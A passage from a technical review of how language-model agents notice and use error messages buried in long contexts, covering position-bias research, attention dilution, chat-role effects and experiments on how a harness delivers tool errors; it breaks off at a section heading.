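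The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without answers, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and news articles. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle. The study reports results for prose filler only for the first five models.

| Model | Worked solutions, 8,000 tokens | Worked solutions, 64,000 | Unanswered problems, 64,000 | Ordinary prose, 64,000 |
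|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −54 | |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −50 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −18 | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −34 | |

Placing the problem at the end controls for length and filler. With worked solutions as filler, models solved problems at the end 86–100% of the time at every length, so neither the amount of text nor its content was enough to cause the failures. Using prose as filler controls for position. In the middle of 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved all 50 problems when the filler was prose but only 8% when it was worked solutions. For most of the models, then, the middle position hurt performance only when the surrounding text resembled the target.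 Qwen 2.5-7B, the smallest model, was the clear exception. GLM-4.7-FlashX also did worse in the middle of prose, but its 14-point drop could be chance.

The models apparently went wrong by answering a neighbouring problem. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the first five models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems. When it was at the end, 22% did, mostly through coincidences between small whole numbers. With 8,000 tokens of worked solutions, every wrong answer from Qwen matched the last solution in the text.

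Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the problem. They tested this at 8,000 tokens with the filler that harmed each model most, which was worked solutions for Qwen and unanswered problems for the rest. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | At the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
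| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 64 | 74 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |

A second copy of the problem in the middle raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy by 52 points but did not help Qwen. With the second copy at the end instead, all nine models scored within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the researchers tried the end copy on the four older models that had lost accuracy among worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 recovered fully, while Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points short. With only 50 problems, those gaps could be chance.

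Zhang and colleagues caution against treating a copy of the error message at the end of the context as a fix. The copy makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more prominent all at once, and any of the three could account for the recovery.

The study's small sample is another limit, since a score near 50% on 50 problems is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Of the 27 changes measured with worked solutions, only six were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2's score in the middle of the unanswered problems rose from 76% to 90% in a second run with different random choices. On multiple-choice science questions at 8,000 tokens, all nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was significant. Newer models did not always have smaller drops. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 22 points on the science questions, compared with 6 for MiMo-v2-Flash.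 The drops also did not always grow with length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points among unanswered problems at 8,000 tokens but 18 at 64,000.

This test is hard to apply to error signals mainly because its target was the task itself, whereas an error message in a tool result is normally a fact that bears on a task the agent already has. A model that answered a neighbouring problem had followed the wrong instruction. When a problem went unanswered, it is especially unclear whether the model overlooked the target or was confused about which problem to answer, and Zhang and colleagues say their data can't fully separate the two. The closest parallel in an agent's history would be a user's instruction from many turns ago with other requests around it.

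### Length, similarity and surrounding text

A context can become harder to use as it grows even if position makes no difference. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around it. Many benchmarks don't separate length from difficulty. In GraphWalks, for example, a longer input also means a larger network to trace, so a lower score could be due to either. Chroma sells a database for retrieving relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

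In Chroma's main experiments, a model had to answer a question from one sentence hidden in a collection of essays or scientific papers. Chroma tested eight input lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. In all of Chroma's experiments, accuracy fell as the input grew. Chroma found no notable variation across the 11 positions.

If length harms every position about equally, an error at the end of a long history may be harder to use than the same error in a short one, even though it comes just before the next action. The maths study suggests this effect may be small, since most models did almost as well at the end of 64,000 tokens as at the end of 8,000. But a whole maths problem immediately before the answer is harder to miss than a one-sentence error.

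Chroma also varied how closely the hidden sentence resembled the question. For each question, it wrote eight sentences that answered it with varying directness and measured their similarity to the question with five text-comparison models. On short inputs, the stronger models could answer from even the least similar sentences. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar ones. Chroma cites NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the target sentence share no key words. For example, one target sentence mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. Errors in agent runs are often this indirect. A message that an access token expires at noon shares no key words with a decision to start a two-hour upload at eleven.

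Distractors, sentences on the same subject that didn't answer the question, also made the task harder. An example is the best writing tip from a professor when the question asked for one from a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with context length. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. An agent's history could be full of such distractors. If an agent fixes an import error at step 6 and meets a similar one at step 30, the earlier message is on the right subject but no longer true. The MRCR test also depends on telling near-identical items apart, so GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that the best current models handle this much better than 2025 models did, at least when the question specifies which item to find.

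Chroma randomly shuffled the sentences of the essays and papers it used as filler, and, unexpectedly, all 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with the original. Chroma does not explain why. Each step in an agent's history follows from the one before, so tests that use random filler may underestimate how hard it is to find something in a real run.

When models searched essays, they found sentences about scientific papers more easily than sentences that matched the essays' own subject, so standing out from the surrounding text seemed to help. When they searched the papers, there was hardly any difference. Chroma considers two subjects too few to generalise from. If the pattern did hold, loud faults, such as an error message in a page of ordinary data, would be easier to find than a wrong number in a column of numbers, because they look less like the text around them.

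A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for two events, although it did. An agent that made this mistake about an earlier error message might rerun the command, which usually takes little time, or conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

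### Errors nobody asked about

In the tests described so far, the prompt tells the model what to look for. The Wikipedia and needle tests give it a question, MRCR a numbered request, and the maths study a problem to solve. But no one asks an agent about the error. The user in the refund example wanted a March total and didn't know the export stopped at row 200.

The question in a retrieval test helps the model in at least two ways. It shows that the text contains something worth finding, and it supplies words to match against. Chroma's results on similarity suggest that the matching words matter more as the input grows. High scores on retrieval tests may therefore overstate how often the same models would notice an error unprompted. But agents have some advantages over models in these tests. A new tool result arrives at the end of the context, and an explicit error message contains words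 that appear many times in most models' training data, next to text about something going wrong. Retrieval tests can't show which of these differences matters more.

A few tests come closer to measuring whether models notice problems unprompted. One is AbsenceBench, which tests whether models recognise that a given piece of text is missing. Chroma cites it and reports that performance there also falls as the input gets longer. The task is similar to spotting a silent fault like the cut-off export, except that the model is told to look for a gap.

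In one Chroma experiment, a model sometimes pointed out an odd word without being asked to look for one. Models were told only to copy exactly a long run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes began by remarking that one word was different, and in some cases it stopped to ask whether it should correct the word or leave it. This usually happened with inputs of 2,500 words or more. Chroma was measuring copying accuracy, so it lowered scores slightly for such remarks and excluded runs in which the model never began copying. It did not report how the remarks varied with the odd word's position. Models put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the start, but this measures how well they keep their place while copying, and a model can copy the word correctly without treating it as odd.

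*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests how safely models behave when they have to infer a harmful request from scattered pieces of text. GPT-oss-120b behaved about equally safely wherever the pieces were in a 16,000-token input, but longer inputs made behaviour less safe overall.

No published long-context benchmark appears to place an unannounced error at different depths in a fixed text and count how often a model mentions it. Tests of agents with growing histories are closer to this, but most don't separate the effect of depth from the effect of step number, a problem covered in a later section.

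The recent retrieval scores narrow the possible explanations for a missed error. When GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to use a passage in the middle of a list, it may have been barely able to retrieve that passage. A model that can reproduce one of eight near-identical replies from a million tokens of conversation could probably quote an error message from step 4 if asked. If such a model continues as though the error never happened, the more likely explanation is that nothing prompted it to look for the error message.

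## Why models use the middle of a long input less well

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which tokens affect one another only through an operation called attention. An old error message can therefore change an agent's next action only through attention. Because of how attention is calculated, a long context weakens the influence of any single message, wherever it is. It is less clear why models use the middle of the context especially poorly. Some researchers attribute this to the design of transformers, and others to the tasks developers train them on.

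### Queries, keys and weights

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. An attention layer multiplies the vector by three tables of numbers learned in training to produce the token's query, key and value. Queries and keys determine how much one token contributes to another, and values are what it contributes.

To update token $i$, the network computes a score for each token $j$ up to and including $i$:

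$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ comes from multiplying the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ entry by entry and adding up the results. It is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by the square root of their length, $d$, keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

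$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{S_{ik}}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The network adds up the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to the old vector of token $i$. This addition, called the residual connection, lets a token's existing information pass through a layer without going through attention. Each layer has several heads, which run this kind of calculation in parallel, each with its own learned tables. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the final layer.

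An agent's choice of action depends heavily on how well the last token's query matches the keys of the earlier text. A question about an error changes the queries and can give the error message a high score. If the latest text is about writing a report, the same message may score no higher than a file listing. This would explain why a model might quote an old error when asked and ignore it otherwise.

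### How length dilutes an error

Suppose a context contains an error message of 50 tokens. In a single head, each token of the message has a score of $s$ and every other token has a score of 0. In a context of $N$ tokens, the share of the weight that goes to the message is

$$\frac{50e^s}{50e^s + (N - 50)}$$

For the message to get half the weight, $50e^s$ must equal $N - 50$, so $s$ must be $\ln((N-50)/50)$.

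| Context length | Score needed for half the weight | Weight if the score stays at ln 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | ln 19, about 2.9 | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | ln 199, about 5.3 | 9% |
| 100,000 tokens | ln 1,999, about 7.6 | 1% |

This illustration simplifies a real network, which has many heads and layers and gives irrelevant tokens varied scores. The formula allows a trained head to give a relevant message a score of 7.6 or more. But softmax can't reduce an irrelevant token's weight to exactly zero, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, so every added token takes some of the weight.

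Text similar to the error message takes more attention weight from it than unrelated text does. If the 1,000-token context held a second 50-token message with the same score, perhaps about an error the agent had already fixed, each message would get 34% of the weight. With five such messages, each would get 17%. This fits the earlier finding that maths problems in the filler did more harm than ordinary prose.

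The calculation doesn't include the message's position. Dilution can therefore explain why accuracy fell with length at every depth in Chroma's tests, but not why models use the middle of a long input less well.

### Why the two ends have an advantage

Position matters partly because of the causal mask, the rule that a token can use only itself and earlier tokens. Earlier tokens can therefore influence more of the input than later ones. This advantage compounds over several layers. Token 4, for example, uses token 1 directly and also uses tokens 2 and 3, which already contain information from token 1. Researchers call this advantage of early text "primacy."

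The advantage of late text, called recency, comes partly from the residual connection. This connection can carry the last token's own information to the output without passing it through attention.

A four-token example shows both effects, assuming each token gives equal weight to itself and each token before it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses this assumption to model an untrained transformer, whose queries and keys don't yet match in any useful way. The table shows how much each input token contributes to the last token's vector.

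| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two attention layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, each half attention and half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

After one layer, token 1 makes up all of its own vector, half of token 2's, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's. In the second layer, token 4, the last token, averages these four shares, so token 1 makes up 0.52 of its vector. The residual connection then restores much of token 4's own share, which leaves a token between the first and last with the smallest share.

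The methods that tell a network the order of its tokens can also favour recent text. ALiBi lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Wu and colleagues found that the more common RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, has a similar but much weaker effect. They calculate that in a network with $t$ layers, a penalty of $m$ per token of distance and no residual connections, a token has the most influence at a distance of about $t/(e^m - 1)$. With 30 layers, that is 285 tokens back for a penalty of 0.1 and nearly 3,000 for a penalty of 0.01. Stronger penalties move this peak towards the end of the text and extra layers move it towards the start, so different models can favour different parts of the text.

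Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested whether these forces account for position bias in real networks. They measured how strongly each input token influenced the predicted next word in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They then predicted this influence from the causal mask, the position method and the strength of each layer's residual connection. The average error across 30 combinations of model and text collection was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. A calculation that ignored residual connections had an error of 0.62, because it assigned nearly all the influence to the first token.

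The profiles were broad and often U-shaped, but most of the tests used only 256 tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped profile, and they leave the link between influence and success at finding information to future work.

### The case that the weakness is built in

Chowdhury makes a stronger claim, that the U-shape exists before any training. Chowdhury argues that Herasimchyk and colleagues could not show this because they measured the strength of the residual connections in trained models. For attention layers alone, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position $x$ in a network with $H$ layers:

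$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the formula gives every position an equal share of influence, defined as 1. With four layers, influence is about 16 at a relative position of 0.01, but only 1.5 at 0.125 and 0.06 at 0.5. Adding residual connections raises influence in the middle somewhat and creates a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and 2,048 tokens of input. The predicted ranking of positions matched the measured ranking almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. Turning RoPE off made almost no difference, so RoPE can't be the source of the bias in an untrained network.

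The pretrained version of the same model still showed the U-shape, averaged over 200 texts. Training widened the gap between the most and least influential positions from about a hundredfold to a thousandfold. The trained model also had local peaks in influence. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks fell where one excerpt met the next. An agent's history has many such joins, because each tool result starts a new block of text. The opening words of an old result might therefore have more influence than the words around them, though this experiment did not include tool results.

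Training widened the advantage for recent text. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls from the first token to the second-last, and only the last token gets the spike. The four-token example has the same shape, with its lowest value at the second-last token. In the trained model, the advantage extended over the final 10–15% of the text. An error message that has just arrived is close to the end but is rarely the last token, so the design alone would do little for it, and it benefits mainly from what the model learned.

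Chowdhury concludes that the lost-in-the-middle effect is "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers", meaning those that write one token at a time, but says in the paper's scope statement that the bias may be surmountable and that influence is not a direct measure of retrieval accuracy. The experiment shows that one small model started with a bias towards the ends of its input and that ordinary training did not remove it, but not that the model failed to find facts in the middle. Recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one, so low average influence in the middle may be partly appropriate. The results are also averaged over 200 texts, so they can't show what happens when one particular sentence in the middle matters a great deal.

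Other mathematical work suggests the effect is less automatic. Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, proved that a toy transformer produces a U-shaped retrieval curve, but only for a limited depth and with random, evenly distributed tokens. Recency in their model comes from an ALiBi-style penalty on distance, not from the residual connection. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, analysed a more general network and found that neither the causal mask nor the residual connection forces a U-shape by itself. Whether one appears also depends on the learned weights, the data and how the model turns its final vectors into output.

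*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that connected the bias to wrong answers. The researchers gave Vicuna-7B, a small open model, questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model paid the most attention to the documents at the start and end, even after the researchers shuffled them. They then treated the attention to a document as the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position. To estimate the bonus, they put a meaningless document in each position and measured the attention it got.

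Subtracting the bonus made attention a much better guide to relevance. When the right document was in the middle, it ranked in the top three by raw attention 21% of the time, compared with 68% after the correction. Applying the correction while the model wrote its answers improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. So the model's attention did reflect the middle document's relevance, but the bonus for other positions outweighed it. This bias is a real obstacle, but not a fixed limit, since a simple subtraction can reduce it. However, Vicuna-7B is now old, and the researchers needed access to its internal weights.

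### The case that training creates it

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that the U-shape is an adaptation to the tasks in a model's training. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on tasks from human memory research. Each model went through 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns 25 times. In the free recall task, it had to reproduce the whole list in any order, and in the running span task, only the last one to seven words.

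| Training task | GPT-2 models | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Nearly perfect recall, starting from the beginning of the list | The same |
| Running span | Better recall of the latest words | The same |
| Both together | U-shaped recall over the whole list | Nearly perfect recall, starting from either end |

The same networks, with the same causal mask and residual connections, had a U-shaped accuracy curve in one condition and not in another. The architecture alone is therefore not enough to cause poor recall from the middle. A second set of experiments, in which the models had to continue a sequence from part of the list, gave similar results, and Llama-3.2 1B again had a much smaller dip than the GPT-2 models.

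Salvatore and colleagues attribute primacy partly to a network's design. When they trained two other kinds of network on free recall, a recurrent network, which reads only from left to right, recalled the start of the list best. T5, which can use both earlier and later words when reading the list, recalled all positions about equally well.

They also examined attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. Disabling the layers with strong sinks lowered recall across the list in the free recall task, most of all at the first word, but had no significant effect on running span. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shape and much of their accuracy. The sinks therefore seem to help models recall a whole list, so removing them to reduce position effects can also make recall worse.

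These experiments show that a mixture of demands can produce the U-shape, but they don't show that it did so in any commercial model. Lists of 64 nouns are far simpler than web pages and code, and nobody knows the exact mix of short-range and long-range demands in a commercial model's training data. Recall was also so close to perfect in some conditions that the experiments could have missed a small weakness caused by the design.

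Wu and colleagues, who mainly study model design, trained tiny attention networks to find the right label among eight pairs of items and labels. When the right pair could be anywhere in the training examples, deeper networks favoured early positions. The U-shape, in which networks do better at both ends than in the middle, appeared only when the right pair in training was always either first or last.

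Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Chowdhury measured how much each position influences a prediction on average, while Salvatore and colleagues measured whether a model could recall an item when its task required it. A position can have little average influence and still supply the right answer when needed, so both results could hold for the same model. But they can't both support the claim that models inevitably answer less accurately when the information they need is in the middle of the input.

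The biases may also differ between layers. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured the importance of each position in each layer of four older models. With ten-word inputs, the last fifth of the positions carried 30–40% of the importance in early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, since the model computes its prediction from the last position and earlier information must have moved there by then. Primacy was weaker and mostly faded with depth. Scrambling the words barely changed these profiles, so they reflect the trained network more than any particular text. With 50-word inputs, importance dipped in the middle.

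### Further training on long documents

If training can cause a model to use the middle of its input less well, more training might also reduce the problem. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, the Hunyuan study mentioned earlier, followed a version of Hunyuan-A13B, a large commercial model, as training on another 200 billion tokens extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the new data consisted of documents longer than 32,000 tokens.

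At several points in training, they hid a sentence at different depths in a long text and measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity measures surprise, and a value of 1 means the model was certain of each token. At first, perplexity was highest for sentences in the middle, but it fell substantially there as training went on. A pass-or-fail score did not capture much of this progress because it reached 100% by 50 billion tokens, while perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion.

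In another test, the researchers kept the amount of text after the sentence fixed and added more text before it. Before the extra training, this made the model less sure of the answer, even though the sentence was no further from the question. After training, the added text made much less difference. The model had apparently become better at ignoring irrelevant text in general, not only at using the middle of the input.

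The researchers also tracked retrieval heads, attention heads that copy text from the relevant passage. From one checkpoint to the next, 24 to 29 of the 30 strongest heads stayed the same, but their scores rose. This suggests that further training mostly strengthened abilities the model already had.

The study covers only one model, and a RoPE setting and the training data were changed together, without separate tests of each. The RoPE change could explain some of the early gains, but it is less likely to explain improvements that continued up to 150 billion tokens. There was also no comparison model trained on the same amount of short text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of long documents from that of more training.

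### Predictions for an old error in an agent's history

These experiments used lists, documents and ordinary text, not agents, so applying them to agents is a matter of inference.

Dilution predicts that an old error and a new one lose weight equally as the history grows, because only length matters, not position. In the toy example, if the harness cut the history from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 but kept the error message word for word, the message's share would rise from 1% to 9%.

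The architectural explanation predicts that models will use an error signal less well once it moves away from the end of the context. Primacy, the advantage of text at the start, would help little because standing instructions and tool descriptions fill the start of an agent's context. If the favoured stretch at the end covered a tenth of the context, roughly as in the trained Qwen2 model, it would span 6,000 tokens of a 60,000-token history. An error would leave that stretch after about ten turns if each turn added 600 tokens. The same decline should appear in models from different developers, since they share the causal mask and residual connections.

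If training demands are the main cause, the effect should vary from model to model. An agent that could solve nearly all its training tasks from the latest tool result would resemble a model trained on running span, and it would neglect old errors wherever they appeared. An agent that often needed details from much earlier would use old errors almost as well as new ones. Training on faults at different depths should then make an agent's use of errors depend less on their position.

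The Hunyuan results suggest that extra training on long documents would make the dip smaller, but that a pass-or-fail test might stop detecting it before it is gone. A model that always quotes an old error correctly when asked may still be less certain about it than about a recent one, and that difference could matter more when nobody asks about the error.

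## Who appears to report the error: tool message, runtime note or new user turn

A chat template joins the messages in a conversation into the single text that a language model reads, and labels each message with a role. The usual roles are the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the model itself and the tools. An error normally reaches an agent in the tool role, but a harness could put the same words in a system message or a new user turn, and the agent could repeat them in its own reasoning.

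The role labels are part of the text, so attention layers can use them, and developers train models to treat the roles differently. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites work on models that learn to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results. It also cites a finding that most chat models trust a claim more when it comes from the user than from the model itself. Two error messages equally close to the model's next action can therefore have different effects.

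### A model's own mistake under other roles

Chen and colleagues tested how roles affect a model's handling of mistakes in its own reasoning, using nine models and three kinds of problem, including school arithmetic and puzzles about the order of five items. They inserted a wrong step into the model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and let the model continue for two turns. For each combination of model and problem type, they kept 30 problems in which the model had not corrected the step, then asked it to audit its reasoning.

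One condition added nothing else. The others also added an exact copy of the wrong step as a user message, as a reply from a calculator tool, or as a system message presented as memory. A separate model judged whether the answer explicitly rejected the wrong step. The table gives the percentage of answers that did so for seven of the 12 combinations.

| Model and problems | Only in the model's reasoning | Also in a user message | Also in a tool result | Also in a memory block |
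|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering | 0 | 80 | 57 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

At least one of the added roles gave a significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations. The tool result, where agents normally meet errors, was never clearly the best place for the copy, and putting the copy there made almost no difference for Llama on arithmetic.

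Repetition alone does not seem to explain these gains. A second copy of the wrong step in the same position, still labelled as the model's reasoning, added only 6.7 points, which could be chance. Setting the copy apart with brackets or a meaningless tag helped somewhat, raising Qwen2.5-72B from 17% to between 33% and 40% on arithmetic, compared with 70% for the memory block.

However, the models' final answers barely changed. They had often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so the role mainly affected whether they pointed out the mistake. The audit request also told them to look for a mistake, and the researchers had selected problems on which the models had already failed to correct the wrong step. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, rejected the wrong step every time, whatever the role.

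The researchers also tried to mislead models on problems the models had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong arithmetic step about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same step came from an outside role. If this carries over to tool faults, an agent that copies a wrong total into its own reasoning may be less likely to question it there than in the tool result. The experiments did not include real tool failures, so this is a guess.

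### Five ways to deliver a tool error

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested how 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters reacted to a failed tool call when the harness presented it in different ways. They divided errors into four kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A service is temporarily unavailable | Repeat the same call |
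| Fixable | A required value is empty | Call again with a corrected value |
| Unrecoverable | The service requires an access token that the agent lacks | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the task |

For the first three kinds, the harness could add a sentence of guidance on which action to take. It could also add a note giving the failed tool's name, its arguments and the error. The note went into a user message, but its opening words identified it as coming from the tool runtime, the software that runs the tools. Woo and colleagues combined these elements into five forms.

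| Form | Failed call and result | What the harness adds | Last message the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing | The tool result |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance | The tool result, ending with the guidance |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance | The user's request, ending with the note and guidance |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance | A new user turn |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance | A new user turn |

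In longer histories, the last message left after the deletion may not come from the user. In that case, C2 puts the note in a new user turn, as C4 does.

The models always produced their most likely output, and the software that ran them gave identical output for identical input, so any difference between two forms on the same case came from the form rather than chance.

### Moving the error and adding guidance

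In their first study, Woo and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios around six read-only tools, such as one that checks a flight's status. They ran each scenario with a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable error. The error either stayed in the tool result or moved into a note that replaced the failed call, and each version ran with and without guidance. That gave 720 conversations for each of six models. The table shows how often each model repeated the call after a transient error, in percent.

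| Model | Tool result only (C0) | Guidance in the tool result (C1) | Note without guidance | Note with guidance (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 23 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the error stayed in the tool result with nothing added, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that the researchers added later repeated it in 32% and 42% of cases. Adding guidance to the tool result worked for only two of the original six models, while the runtime note worked for all six.

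A model can notice the error and still score low here. An agent that told the user about the outage, for example, would be marked wrong, because the scoring counts only a repeated call as correct. Qwen3-8B never repeated the call after a transient error, corrected 2% of fixable calls and stopped after every unrecoverable error. A model that stopped after any error would score almost the same.

The note without guidance seems to have made some models more willing to call the tool again, even when they should have stopped. After unrecoverable errors, Qwen3-8B stopped in 60% of cases, down from 100%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell to 30%. Adding guidance to the note brought both back to 100%. But the guidance states the right action, so these scores measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can work out what went wrong.

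### When Llama models would not stop

Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite. It usually corrected fixable calls, so it was responding to the errors, but it stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable errors. When the note and guidance replaced the failed call, it never stopped. In 55 of 60 such scenarios it kept calling the same tool until it reached the five-turn limit.

Stronger wording did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in none of the 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again". Putting the note in a system message or writing it as if it came from the user made no difference either. But when a new user message followed the failed call and its result, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. It also stopped in 58 of 60 when its history contained three failed calls. For this model, the sequence of messages mattered more than the warning's content or apparent source.

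Woo and colleagues therefore designed C3, which keeps the failure and adds a user turn after it. They tested all five forms on 60 new scenarios, with seven models of 3 to 35 billion parameters and six of 27 to 70 billion. After unrecoverable errors, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the plain tool result, 100% with C3, and only 2% with C2, where the harness deletes the failed call. Llama-3.1-8B needed both the record of the failure and the new user turn. It stopped in 98% of cases with C3 but in none with C4, which has the new turn without the record.

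The choice mattered much less for models other than Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Across all models, C3 scored 3.9 points higher than C2 in the smaller group and 5.3 points higher in the larger one. Without those two models, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with C3.

### Errors inserted into real coding sessions

The researchers also took 30 points from six real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent: 20 file reads, seven test runs and three directory listings. At each point they inserted a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable error, which gave 90 cases per form. They tested one model from each size group and left out C4, which produces the same messages as C2 in these histories. The C0 figures below are calculated from the reported gains.

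| Form | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, correct actions | Qwen3.6-27B, correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result only (C0) | about 21% | about 23% |
| Note in place of the failure (C2) | 51.1% | 45.6% |
| Note in a new turn after the failure (C3) | 55.6% | 57.8% |

C3 beat C0 by 34.4 points for both models. C3 repeats the error, adds guidance and opens a new user turn, so the role may account for only part of the gain.

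The evidence that C3 is better than C2 on real histories is weaker. The difference was significant only for Qwen3.6-27B, and the 90 cases came from 19 of the agent's messages. A response counted as correct if any of its calls was the right action. When the researchers counted responses with additional calls as wrong, the 12-point difference for Qwen3.6-27B fell to 6.7 points and was no longer significant.

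The models also did much worse in the real sessions than in the invented scenarios. Given a note with guidance, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose correctly in at least 98% of cases of every kind in the first study, but reached only 51.1% in the real sessions. The error was the newest event in both settings, so its distance from the decision can't explain the drop. The real histories contained ongoing work, and the agent often made several calls at once, but the results don't establish which difference mattered.

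### Effects on whole tasks

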